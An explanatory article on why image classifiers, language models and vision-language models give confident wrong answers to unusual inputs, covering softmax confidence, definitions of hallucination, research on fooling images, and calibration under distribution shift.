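# AI hallucination caused by unusual or confounding inputs

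## Hallucination, misclassification and unusual inputs

AI hallucination caused by unusual or confounding inputs is a failure in which an AI model receives something its training did not prepare it for and returns a confident answer that neither the input nor the facts support. It occurs in image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories; in language models, which continue a text; and in vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. The inputs can be simple. *AI hallucinations* (2018), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, listed several that got more or less sensible text out of Google Translate, including random strings of vowels, the Vietnamese alphabet, a single Japanese character typed repeatedly, and random banging on a Thai keyboard. Unlike adversarial examples, which are deliberately designed to make a model err, these inputs took no engineering.

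### From input to answer

Part of the reason why the software does not ask lies in the last step of its computation. An image reaches a classifier as a grid of numbers. Layer after layer of arithmetic, tuned during training, boils the grid down to a shorter list of numbers called features, $z_1, \dots, z_I$. The final layer then computes one raw score, the logit, for each label in a fixed set:

$$h_j = \sum_i z_i W_{ij} + b_j$$

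Here $h_j$ is the logit for label $j$, and the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are numbers that come out of training. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, so a function called softmax rescales them into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{h_j}}{\sum_k e^{h_k}}$$

Every $p_j$ is positive, and they sum to one. The classifier's answer is the label with the largest probability, and that probability is its softmax confidence.

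Suppose a classifier has two labels, "pneumonia" and "healthy", and an image produces logits of 2 and −1. Then $e^{2}$ is about 7.39 and $e^{-1}$ about 0.37, so the softmax confidence in pneumonia is 7.39 divided by 7.76, or 95%. Another image with logits of −5 and −8 also gets 95%, because only the gap between the logits affects the result. Its much lower logits might indicate that neither label fits, but the softmax confidence doesn't reflect this. The two probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "neither".

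A language model performs the same operation for each token it writes. Tokens are words or fragments of words, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the final layer computes one logit per token in the vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a special end marker. Vision-language models typically produce text the same way. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the usual design as a language model whose output head consists of a linear projection, which is the weighted sum above, followed by softmax. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination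 Detection*, treat next-token prediction as a classification task so that they can use techniques developed in computer vision for detecting unusual images.

The analogy breaks down in one helpful way. Tokens can spell out "I don't know" or "there is no picture attached", so a language model has the means of abstention, that is, of declining to answer or saying that the input does not support an answer. A classifier with two labels has no such means unless its developers build one in. (Having the means is no guarantee of using them, since next-word training rewards a guess even where the model lacks the information.)

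A language model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than claims, so these probabilities are an unreliable measure of its confidence in a claim. If a right answer has two equally likely wordings that begin differently, neither opening token can get more than half of the probability, however well established the fact. Conversely, a token in a false sentence can be almost certain because grammar requires it. When people call a chatbot's false answer confident, they often mean that the text states it without hedging, not that the model gave it a high probability.

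### What counts as a hallucination

A misclassification occurs when a system assigns an input to the wrong category from a fixed set. A hallucination is a confident output stating something that neither the input nor the facts support. The definition of misclassification is largely uncontroversial, but this definition of hallucination is one of many. For *AI Hallucinations*, Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024) searched fourteen databases for papers from 2013 to autumn 2023, went through 3,753 records, and found 333 that defined the term for language models. They found no agreed definition, and some of the characteristics that different fields attach to the word contradict one another.

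Much of the disagreement concerns what to check the output against. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a model that receives the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London", followed by the question of where Holmes lives, and replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries may count that as a hallucination, since it contradicts the source text. A researcher who works on factual questions may not, since it is true. Their remedy is to make anyone who uses the word specify three things:

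- a reference world, meaning whatever fixes what is true (a document, a database, the real world, the state of a game);
- a view, meaning the part of that world relevant to the input at hand;
- a conflict policy, meaning which source wins when two of them disagree.

An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. A claim can also be judged "unknown", which does not count as false. Evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true", because the hedge changes the claim.

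In another of their constructed cases, a user writes that Freedonia lies on the east coast, above New York, and asks for its capital. The software retrieves a document that describes Freedonia as a fictional country from the 1933 Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, with no capital. The model replies that the capital is Freedstadt, on the eastern coast, and that the country has two million inhabitants. Liu, Gangal and colleagues mark the capital and its location as false and the population as unknown. Under the definition given above, the population figure is also a hallucination, because nothing supports it. This difference matters particularly for unusual inputs, because a strange question often draws out statements that nobody could check. The Holmes reply is not a hallucination under this definition, because the facts support it even though the supplied sentence does not.

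There is no clear line between misclassification and hallucination, and the same event has been called both. For *Hallucination In Object Detection*, Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) collected 10,000 photographs of bicycles and recorded whether each of 22 parts was intact, damaged, absent or occluded. They trained models on 8,000 of the photographs and tested them on the other 2,000. One model, a whole-image classifier that gives a yes or no for each part, marked 91% of the parts that were present as present, but it did the same for 32% of the parts that the researchers counted as missing. In classification terms, these are simply errors. Kayhan and colleagues call them hallucinations, which makes sense because the model detects a saddle, for example, on a bicycle that has none.

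The same study tested three object detectors, models that draw a box around each object they find. RetinaNet and YOLOv3 drew boxes for almost 80% of the missing parts somewhere in the picture, and Faster R-CNN did so for 32%. When the researchers counted only boxes that substantially overlapped the place where the part should have been, the shares fell to about 20% for RetinaNet and YOLOv3 and 14% for Faster R-CNN.

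These figures probably overstate how often the models reported things that were not there. "Missing" covers occluded parts as well as absent ones. Going by the dataset's overall proportions (19.5% absent, 14% occluded), about two in five of the missing parts were hidden, some of them only partly. One photograph shows a bicycle with a plastic bag over its saddle. A model that reports the saddle is counted as hallucinating, even though it is very likely right.

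Other vision researchers use the term even more broadly. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) defines object hallucination as the prediction of non-existent or incorrect objects, in object detection or in image captions. "Incorrect" includes a real dog that a detector labels a cat, which most people would simply call a misclassification. The two terms are not interchangeable, however. If a classifier picks the wrong label at 51%, it has misclassified the image, but with low confidence. A chatbot that invents a journal article has hallucinated without choosing from a fixed set of categories.

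### The word and its history

"Hallucination" has had several meanings in computing, some of them positive. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces the term to a 1982 paper on text processing, which used it for complete misreadings that a program delivered with no sign of trouble. That is close to the present sense. In image processing, it was used in 1985 and 1999 for output that was literally false but useful, and Maleki and colleagues cite work from 2000 in which software added pixels to a low-resolution image to make it more usable. They date the machine-translation sense to 2017, when researchers described output that was fluent but unrelated to the source sentence. Liu, Gangal and colleagues say the notion originated in translation research, citing a 2019 paper, but the older uses contradict this. In March 2018, a *Wired* article quoted by Language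 Log applied the word to deliberate attacks that fool AI systems into "perceiving things that aren't there". ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, brought the term into general use. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions outside computer science from before that date, and by the end of 2023 "hallucinate" was a word of the year.

The main objection to the term "hallucination" is that these systems don't perceive anything. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an appropriate stimulus. LaCroix and colleagues argue that a language model that outputs a fictitious citation is producing a sequence of words that its training data made likely, not imagining or misperceiving something. Østergaard and colleagues, psychiatric critics whose argument is reported by Maleki and colleagues, add that the errors arise from data and prompts, not from an absent stimulus.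 This matters especially for unusual inputs, where there is nearly always a stimulus, often a very odd one, and the model responds to it wrongly. The closest match to the clinical meaning is probably a vision-language model that describes a picture nobody attached. The alternative terms also have problems. "Confabulation" and "delusion" come from mental health too, and "fabrication" suits an invented citation much better than a phantom bicycle saddle. "Hallucination" is serviceable as a name for a type of output, as long as it doesn't imply an inner experience.

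### Six kinds of unusual input

A model's training distribution is the population of inputs that its training examples came from, and an out-of-distribution input is one from a different population. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the two forms that researchers usually distinguish. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labels stay the same. If $x$ is an image and $y$ is its label, the distribution $P(x)$ differs between training and use, but $P(y \mid x)$, the chance of each label given the image, does not. For example, a sketch of a dog has the same label as a photograph of one. In semantic shift, the labels themselves are new, so the right label for an input had probability zero in training.

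Both definitions work well for a classifier with a fixed set of labels and a known training set. They work less well for a vision-language model, because its categories are open-ended and its developers often do not release the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it included a given image. Some troublesome inputs also have little to do with either definition. The question about Freedonia, for example, differs from an ordinary geography question only in that the country does not exist.

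"Unusual input" is therefore the more useful general term. It covers any input that training did not prepare the model to handle, whether strange, misleading, missing or senseless. Such inputs can be sorted fairly well by two questions: whether a right answer exists, and whether the model can express it. If no right answer exists, the right response is to say so, and the second question becomes whether the model has a way to do that.

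| Kind of input | Example | Does a right answer exist? | Can the model express the right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known object in unfamiliar form | A faint chest X-ray, shown to a pneumonia classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Known object with a misleading cue | A bicycle without a saddle, shown to a classifier that lists the parts present | Yes: there is no saddle | Yes |
| Thing outside the label set | A photograph of a cat, shown to a pneumonia classifier | Yes: it is a cat | No |
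| Missing or mismatched evidence | A question to a chatbot about a picture that nobody attached | No | Yes, in words |
| Question with a false premise | "What is the capital of Freedonia?" | No | Yes, in words |
| Nonsense | Random vowels, sent to a translation system | No | Doubtful |

A misleading cue is a feature that accompanied the right answer in training but does not determine it. In the bicycle example, the cue is everything around the empty seat post. Kayhan and colleagues plotted the average position and size of the 22 parts across their photographs, and the plot showed a recognisable bicycle. The positions are so regular that a model can do well in training by learning where a saddle goes, with little checking of whether one is there. The researchers suggest that their detectors did something like this, but they left a proper test to later work.

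"Missing or mismatched evidence" covers two situations with the same practical result. In one, the model lacks the evidence it needs, as with the absent picture. In the other, it has conflicting evidence, such as a photograph of one thing with a caption naming another. Huang and colleagues call the first ignorance and the second conflict. A false premise, meaning something untrue that a question takes for granted, resembles mismatched evidence, but it contradicts facts about the world rather than another part of the input. A model given only the question must therefore rely on its training to correct the premise.

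The "doubtful" for nonsense reflects the software's purpose. A translation system writes in tokens, so it could in principle produce the sentence "this is not Vietnamese", but its job is to turn text in one language into text in another, and that sentence would not be a translation. A commenter on the Language Log post who worked on Siri, Apple's voice assistant, described a similar problem. Siri would pick up gibberish in background noise and give an odd reply, which the commenter considered better than ignoring a real command that it had not fully made out.

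### A faint X-ray and a cat

Suppose a hospital sends the pneumonia classifier a badly underexposed chest X-ray of a patient who has pneumonia. A right answer exists, and it is one of the two labels. If the logits are −1 for "pneumonia" and 2 for "healthy", the model misclassifies the image as "healthy" with 95% confidence. The error is serious for the patient, but the classifier could have labeled the image correctly, and might have done so if its training set had included more faint X-rays.

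Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a cat to a classifier that labels chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "healthy". The correct answer is that the image is not a chest X-ray, but the classifier has no output for that. Softmax divides 100% between the two labels, so the classifier might report a 95% probability that the cat photograph shows pneumonia. An even split would indicate less confidence, but it still would not mean "this is not a chest X-ray". The classifier gives the same output for a genuine chest X-ray on which the signs are evenly balanced, so whoever reads the result cannot tell the two apart.

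The cat example is hypothetical, but Wollek, Willem and colleagues (2022) tested a realistic version in *A knee cannot have lung disease*. They trained CheXnet, a widely used chest X-ray classifier, on 78,468 chest X-rays, then tested it on three sets of 3,860 X-rays each, one of hands, one of arms and shoulders, and one of assorted body parts. CheXnet screened out none of them. Such images can reach chest classifiers because hospital staff tag images by hand and sometimes mix them up when a patient has had several body parts X-rayed. The paper reports no screening results for photographs, which do not normally enter a radiology department's system.

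The unmodified model had no mechanism for rejecting an image, so a failure rate of 100% was more or less guaranteed before the test. Wollek and colleagues make the stronger claim that the model classed all of these images as having lung disease. The failure rate alone does not establish this, because their version of CheXnet also had a "no finding" label for healthy chests and could have accepted a knee image without diagnosing disease.

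CheXnet scores each of its 15 labels separately, using the sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-h})$, instead of softmax to turn each logit $h$ into a probability. The probabilities need not add up to one, so for a picture of a hand all 15 could in principle have been close to zero. Softmax is therefore not the whole explanation for why models give answers for inputs outside their label set. An output that could mean "none of these" is of little use if no one has trained the model to produce it or set a threshold for reading it.

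The example also shows that an input is unusual only relative to a model. If the classifier had a third label, "not a chest X-ray", and were trained on enough images of that kind, it would be able to give a correct answer for the cat. For a vision-language model asked what the photograph shows, the cat is a very ordinary input. An X-ray, however, can be so faint that no radiologist could read it. It is then a case of missing evidence rather than a known object in unfamiliar form, though no one can say exactly at which level of exposure this happens.

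When the input is a known object in unfamiliar form, or one with a misleading cue, the model fails if it gives a wrong answer. It also fails if it declines an input that it could have answered correctly, such as the faint but readable X-ray, which is called false abstention. For the cat, the absent picture, the capital of Freedonia and the random vowels, the model fails if it answers at all. Neither "pneumonia" nor "healthy" is a better answer for a cat, so making the classifier more accurate on chest X-rays does not help. A model with this problem can still score well on a test made up only of chest X-rays, because the test includes no inputs that it should decline.

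### Ordinary questions cause hallucination too

Lin and colleagues write that out-of-distribution data can trigger hallucinations, but that not all hallucinations come from a shift in distribution. Huang and colleagues offer some supporting measurements from four fairly small vision-language models. They used the features that enter the output head to estimate how far the internal evidence for an output was in conflict and how far it was lacking (ignorance). Hallucinations went with high conflict, and failures on out-of-distribution images with high ignorance. This suggests, but does not prove, that the two problems are at least partly distinct inside the model, since the researchers had sorted their test cases into those categories beforehand and a single bad answer can belong to both.

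The everyday cases are more persuasive. Liu, Gangal and colleagues give the invented example of a model that answers "Haruki Murakami" when asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. The winner was Jon Fosse. The question is ordinary, with a true premise and one right answer, a name that any language model can write. Google Translate produced real examples in 2018. A reader of the Language Log post pointed out that keyboard banging was not the only source of strange translations, and gave a normal, grammatical Hungarian sentence that called vizslas, a breed of dog, the aristocrats of the dog world. Google Translate's English version gave that title to aquariums instead.

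## Why models are confident about inputs unlike their training data

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so it doesn't measure how familiar an input is. An ordinary classifier learns only $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each label given the input, and not $P(x)$, which reflects how common such inputs were in training. An input unlike anything in the training set can therefore still produce a wide gap between logits, and so high confidence.

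### Further along the same line

With two labels, softmax confidence is a function of the gap $g$ between the two logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Suppose the pneumonia classifier has a single layer and no offsets, so each logit is a weighted sum of pixel values. If an X-ray produces a logit gap of 2 in favour of pneumonia, the softmax confidence is 88%. Multiplying every pixel value by five also multiplies the gap by five, to 10, which raises the confidence to 99.995%. The odds in favour of pneumonia rise from about 7 to 1 to about 22,000 to 1, even though the second image resembles nothing in training, because many of its pixels are several times brighter than white.

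Training doesn't correct this, because no training image is that far out. Training adjusts the weights until the right label scores well above the others on ordinary X-rays, and the model then uses the same weights on every other input.

The same gap between the top logit and the others gives lower confidence when a classifier has more labels. If a classifier has 1,000 labels and its top logit exceeds each of the others by 2, its softmax confidence is only 0.7%. Reaching 95% takes a gap of nearly 10. But the gap still widens as an input moves away from the training data, so with more labels the input only has to move farther before the classifier becomes highly confident.

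### The theorem on ReLU networks

Real classifiers have many layers, with a simple nonlinear function between them. A common choice is ReLU, $\max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the extra layers don't stop the gap from growing.

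Their theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling, and with ReLU or its variant leaky ReLU as the only nonlinear function between layers. Such a network is piecewise linear (strictly, piecewise affine). The space of possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within region $l$ the logits are

$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

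where the matrix $V^l$ has one row of weights per label and $a^l$ is a list of offsets. There is one further condition: no $V^l$ may contain two identical rows. Then for almost any input $x$, and any $\epsilon > 0$ however small, there is a factor $\alpha > 0$ and a label $k$ such that the network's softmax confidence in $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the confidence tends to 100%.

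The proof follows the ray that starts at the origin (for images, an all-black picture) and passes through $x$. Each region is convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a ray that leaves it cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter a region $t$ that it never leaves.

From there on, the deep network behaves like the single-layer classifier above. The gap between label $k$ and a rival $j$ is

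$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the weights and offset for label $k$ in region $t$. Take $k$ to be the label with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. The number multiplying $\alpha$ is then positive for every rival, so every gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the offsets stay fixed and cease to matter. "Almost any" is there to exclude inputs for which two labels tie exactly.

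Hein and colleagues consider the condition on identical rows very weak, since a normally trained network is unlikely to violate it unless its output is constant. The theorem does not guarantee that the network assigns the same label far out as it does to $x$, and it sets no limit on how far out one has to go.

Dividing all the logits by a constant does not fix this overconfidence, because the gap between them still grows without limit. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because the model's confidence is high. Softmax alone does not cause the problem. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function (RBF) networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples. Each example's contribution fades quickly with distance, so far from all of them every logit approaches zero and each of the $K$ labels gets a probability of about $1/K$, as desired.

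### Unrecognisable images and "rubbish" inputs

Experiments made the problem famous several years before the theorem. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) tested AlexNet, a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs with 1,000 labels. They evolved images by making random changes and keeping those that raised AlexNet's confidence in some label. One method started from noise and changed pixels independently, while the other produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition. Both yielded images that people could not recognise but that AlexNet labelled as familiar objects with at least 99.6% confidence.

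The pixel method reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 labels after 20,000 generations, although it reached 99% or more for 45 of them. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for recognisable pictures, but the patterned images contained only some features of the labelled objects. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white.

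Confidence about unfamiliar images makes sense if the network learned $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given an image. Red stitching distinguishes a baseball from the other 999 categories, even in an image with no ball. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier divides the whole space of images among its labels, so each label gets a region far larger than its training photographs occupy. An image can be far from the region's boundaries and also far from any of those photographs.

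Evolved images show that classifiers can confidently label nonsense, but because a search found them, they are weak evidence of how often a system would meet such inputs by accident. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) use the term "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would assign to none of the training categories. They argue that a classifier given such an input should assign almost equal probability to every category. They fed random noise, rather than images found by a search, to several classifiers and counted an error whenever any label got more than 50%.

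| Classifier | Errors on noise | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maxout network with softmax, handwritten digits | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| The same, with a separate sigmoid for each digit | 68% | 87.9% |
| Single-layer softmax model, handwritten digits | 59.8% | 70.8% |
| RBF network, handwritten digits | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network, ten kinds of object | 93.4% | 84.4% |

Replacing softmax with separate sigmoids reduced the overconfidence, but most of it remained. The single-layer model was overconfident too, so depth is not the cause. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the problem to linearity, because linear models give more extreme outputs far from the training data than near it. Maxout networks, like ReLU networks, are piecewise linear.

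The RBF network had a perfect score, but its average confidence on genuine handwritten digits was only 60.6%. When the researchers tried deeper models of this sort, every version that resisted deliberate attack had high error even on its training set. They conclude that models designed to be easy to train have ended up easily misled.

Later networks still have this problem. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the evolution experiments on AlexNet and two newer classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. With the original settings, the pixel method reached a median confidence of 26% on AlexNet, 29% on ResNet-50 and 95% on ViT-B/16. Patterned images reached 91% on AlexNet, 52% on ResNet-50 and 79% on ViT-B/16. The paper also introduced a search method that produced almost entirely black images, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. These images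 got median confidences between 97% and 99.6% on all three classifiers.

Training a network to recognize such images does not reliably prevent the problem. Nguyen and colleagues retrained AlexNet with an extra label for fooling images, and its median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method did not help their digit classifier, even after 15 rounds. When Gupta and colleagues retrained AlexNet, its confidence in patterned images fell only from 91% to 84%, and their near-black images still fooled all three networks.

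A related experiment, in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), altered real photographs without changing the original classifier's answers. CLIP, a broadly trained image-and-text model, served as a stand-in for human viewers. At the strongest setting, the original classifiers still scored 100%, while CLIP recognised only 24% of the images from one dataset and 33% from ImageNet. With random noise of the same strength, CLIP still recognised 61% of the ImageNet images. A classifier can thus remain confident when an image has lost most of what makes it recognisable.

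### Pixel values have limits

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and pixel values stay within a fixed range, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 255.

The noise experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues are open to a similar objection. Their noise came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The paper gives a scale of 0 to 1 for pixel values in its other digit experiments. If the digit classifiers in the noise experiments used the same scale, about two-thirds of the noise values fell outside the range of possible pixel values.

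Hein and colleagues took random noise images and looked for the smallest factor by which they had to multiply the pixel values to bring a classifier to 99.9% confidence. The median was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 28.1 for one of house numbers. In a variant that forced the rescaled values back into the legal range, confidence still exceeded 95% in 98.7% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the dataset. So legal images can produce the effect, but these images were hardly random any more. Multiplying noise by 28 and cutting it off at 1 turns about 96% of the values to maximum brightness, leaving a nearly white image with a few specks.

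The measurements without rescaling are more informative about accidental failures. They show the average softmax confidence of four ordinary classifiers on their own test images, on smoothed noise within the valid pixel range, and on images from other datasets.

| Trained on | Own test images | Noise | Other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99% | 46% | Letters 82%, clothing 65%, grey photographs 49% |
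| House numbers | 98% | 72% | Objects 73%, classrooms 72% |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 95% | 83% | House numbers 80%, other objects 76%, classrooms 74% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 75% | 61% | Classrooms 59%, house numbers 57%, other objects 56% |

Average confidence was lower on unfamiliar images in every case, so it carries some information about familiarity. But it was always far too high, since an even split across the classes would give 10% in the first three rows and 1% in the last. The digit classifier's confidence varied fairly sensibly, from highest on letters to lower on clothing and lowest on grey photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier, by contrast, was more confident about noise than about classrooms.

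Hein and colleagues then trained the CIFAR-10 classifier to give every label the same probability on noise. Its confidence fell to 10% on noise and from 80% to 33% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Its confidence on the other objects and the classrooms hardly changed. The classifier had learned to recognise noise and some similar images, but not unfamiliar images in general.

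### Networks outside the theorem

Many current networks don't meet the theorem's conditions at all. Transformers, the design behind ViT-B/16 and most language models, typically include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size. If the input is five times larger, this step takes most of the increase out again. (For a language model the question of scaling hardly arises, because its inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and nobody can multiply a word by five.)

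*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses idealised networks of infinite width, trained to convergence on squared error. It proves that without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets as inputs move away from the training data. If the network has even one such layer, anywhere, the expected output stays within a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training set. Small real networks behaved as predicted. Those without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the training data, while those with it soon levelled off.

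A model can still be very confident when its output is bounded. A logit gap that levels off at 10 means 99.995% confidence between two labels, and the bound that Ziomek and colleagues derived becomes looser as the training set grows. They also show that the bound depends on how training proceeds, since other weights could fit the same data equally well and still give unlimited outputs. Gupta and colleagues found that ViT-B/16 was the easiest of their three networks to fool with unstructured pixels, even though it has layer normalisation throughout.

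### The drift towards a cautious guess

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that models usually become less confident as inputs grow stranger. They trained image and text models on eight datasets and tested them on material that differed from the training data to various degrees, including noisy photographs, sketches, artistic renderings, skin images from other countries and reviews by other customers. The more a test set differed, the closer the outputs came to one fixed prediction, whatever the input was.

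The fixed prediction was approximately what the researchers call the optimal constant solution, the best answer a model could give without looking at the input:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training set and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a classifier with the usual loss, the solution is each label's share of the training set. With ten equally common labels, the solution gives each label 10%, which is the least confident answer possible.

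Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features inside the network. Each layer multiplies the features it receives by its weights and adds offsets. In a trained network, familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly in the few directions to which the next layer's weights respond. The features of a strange input lie partly outside those directions, so multiplication shrinks them, and the effect accumulates from layer to layer. By the final layer, little of the input's signal is left, and the offsets largely determine the output. The offsets alone produced an output close to the optimal constant solution. The same shrinking appeared in small networks with and without layer normalisation, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

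I would not read too much into the test with customer reviews, because the researchers kept only the reviews that the model had got wrong. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice favours the hypothesis. The image results, which make up most of the evidence, don't have this problem.

In two clear exceptions, the outputs moved away from the constant. The first occurred when the researchers deliberately made small changes to handwritten digits to cause errors, and the features grew instead of shrinking. The second was accidental. A model that estimated age from photographs of faces drifted towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but away from it when they contained speckled noise, and it gave higher ages as the noise increased. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. *Target-Agnostic Calibration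 under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers a similar but more general explanation: changes in weather, lighting or sensors mostly alter the fine detail of an image, and networks often rely on it as a shortcut to the label.

The constant is also more confident when the training set is less balanced. If 90% of the X-rays used to train the pneumonia classifier were labelled "healthy", its optimal constant solution is 90% "healthy". If a cat photograph made the classifier's output revert fully to that constant, the classifier would label the photograph "healthy" with 90% confidence.

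A standard classifier does not abstain even when its probabilities are almost evenly split, since it still returns whichever label is slightly ahead. Kang and colleagues compared standard classifiers with models trained to predict a reward of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common labels, always picking the same one earns an average reward of −3.5, so the constant solution favours abstaining. As the inputs became less like the training data, the reward-predicting models abstained more often, while the standard classifiers almost never did.

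The results of Hein and Kang are compatible because they concern different kinds of unusual input. Hein's theorem applies to a ReLU network when the input can grow without limit. This seldom happens with photographs, but it easily happens with measurements. For example, entering a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms multiplies it by a thousand. Kang's drift applies when inputs stay within their normal range but lose the structure that the network's weights respond to, as with blur, most noise and unfamiliar styles. It fails when a distortion resembles a feature the network responds to, or when someone deliberately searches for an input that does. The drift is also a tendency in averages. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 83% on noise, which is lower than its 95% on test images but far above the 10% of an even guess among ten classes.

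### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 images with 80% confidence, about 800 of the labels are correct. To measure departures from this, researchers usually sort predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_j) - \text{conf}(B_j)\,\bigr|$$

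Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $\text{acc}(B_j)$ is the share of correct predictions in bin $B_j$, and $\text{conf}(B_j)$ is the average confidence in that bin. Suppose a classifier labels 600 X-rays at 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, then labels another 400 at 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, which means the confidence is off by seven percentage points on average.

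The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides all logits by one number, the temperature. Developers choose it to reduce the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on a set of familiar images. With a temperature of 2, a logit gap of 2 becomes 1, and the confidence falls from 88% to 73%.

Correcting a model's confidence with a fixed temperature can work very well on familiar data, but it can't be relied on elsewhere, because calibration depends on both the model and the population of inputs. If fog cuts a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 60% but its average confidence only from 90% to 85%, no one could have worked out the size of that gap from the clear-weather images. With two labels, a fixed temperature doesn't even change the order of the predictions by confidence, so if a cat photograph had a higher confidence than a faint X-ray before the correction, it still does afterwards.

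Softmax confidence cannot be calibrated for inputs that fit none of a classifier's labels. If a classifier has two labels, neither of which is "cat", every answer it gives to a cat photograph is wrong. A calibrated confidence would therefore be zero, but the top label always gets at least 50%.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) summarises two earlier findings. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely fixed this on familiar data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections were not enough when the data changed, and that ensembles, which combine the outputs of several networks, worked better.

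Some newer image classifiers are better calibrated on corrupted photographs than on ordinary ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs (ResNet, ViT and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for the less accurate ViT. The study also tested all six on photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As the corruption worsened, the older models became more overconfident, while the newer models' calibration error fell even though they made more mistakes.

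Corruption also raised the newer models' confidence relative to their accuracy, though by less, and because these models started out underconfident, the two errors partly cancelled. Temperature scaling, the standard correction, can therefore make calibration worse on corrupted images. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but did so by removing the underconfidence that would have partly offset the effect of corruption. For EVA, it increased calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth.

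The improvement doesn't carry over to every field. Hekler and colleagues adapted ConvNeXt, BEiT, ResNet and ViT to medical images. When they corrupted photographs of skin lesions, all four models made more mistakes and their calibration error rose, as in older work. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet comes less from the newer networks' design than from earlier training on large numbers of similar pictures. If so, it should be weakest for inputs least like those pictures. However, their study doesn't isolate the cause, because the newer models differ from the older ones in several respects.

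*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports the same difficulty with satellite images, in tests of geospatial foundation models. These are large networks pretrained on data about the Earth's surface and then adapted to particular tasks. Under heavy simulated cloud, one model had a calibration error of 0.400, and temperature scaling on clear images did not reduce it (0.403). Ensembles helped somewhat but left large errors. An output layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at comparable accuracy, which suggests that changing the model can do more than correcting its output.

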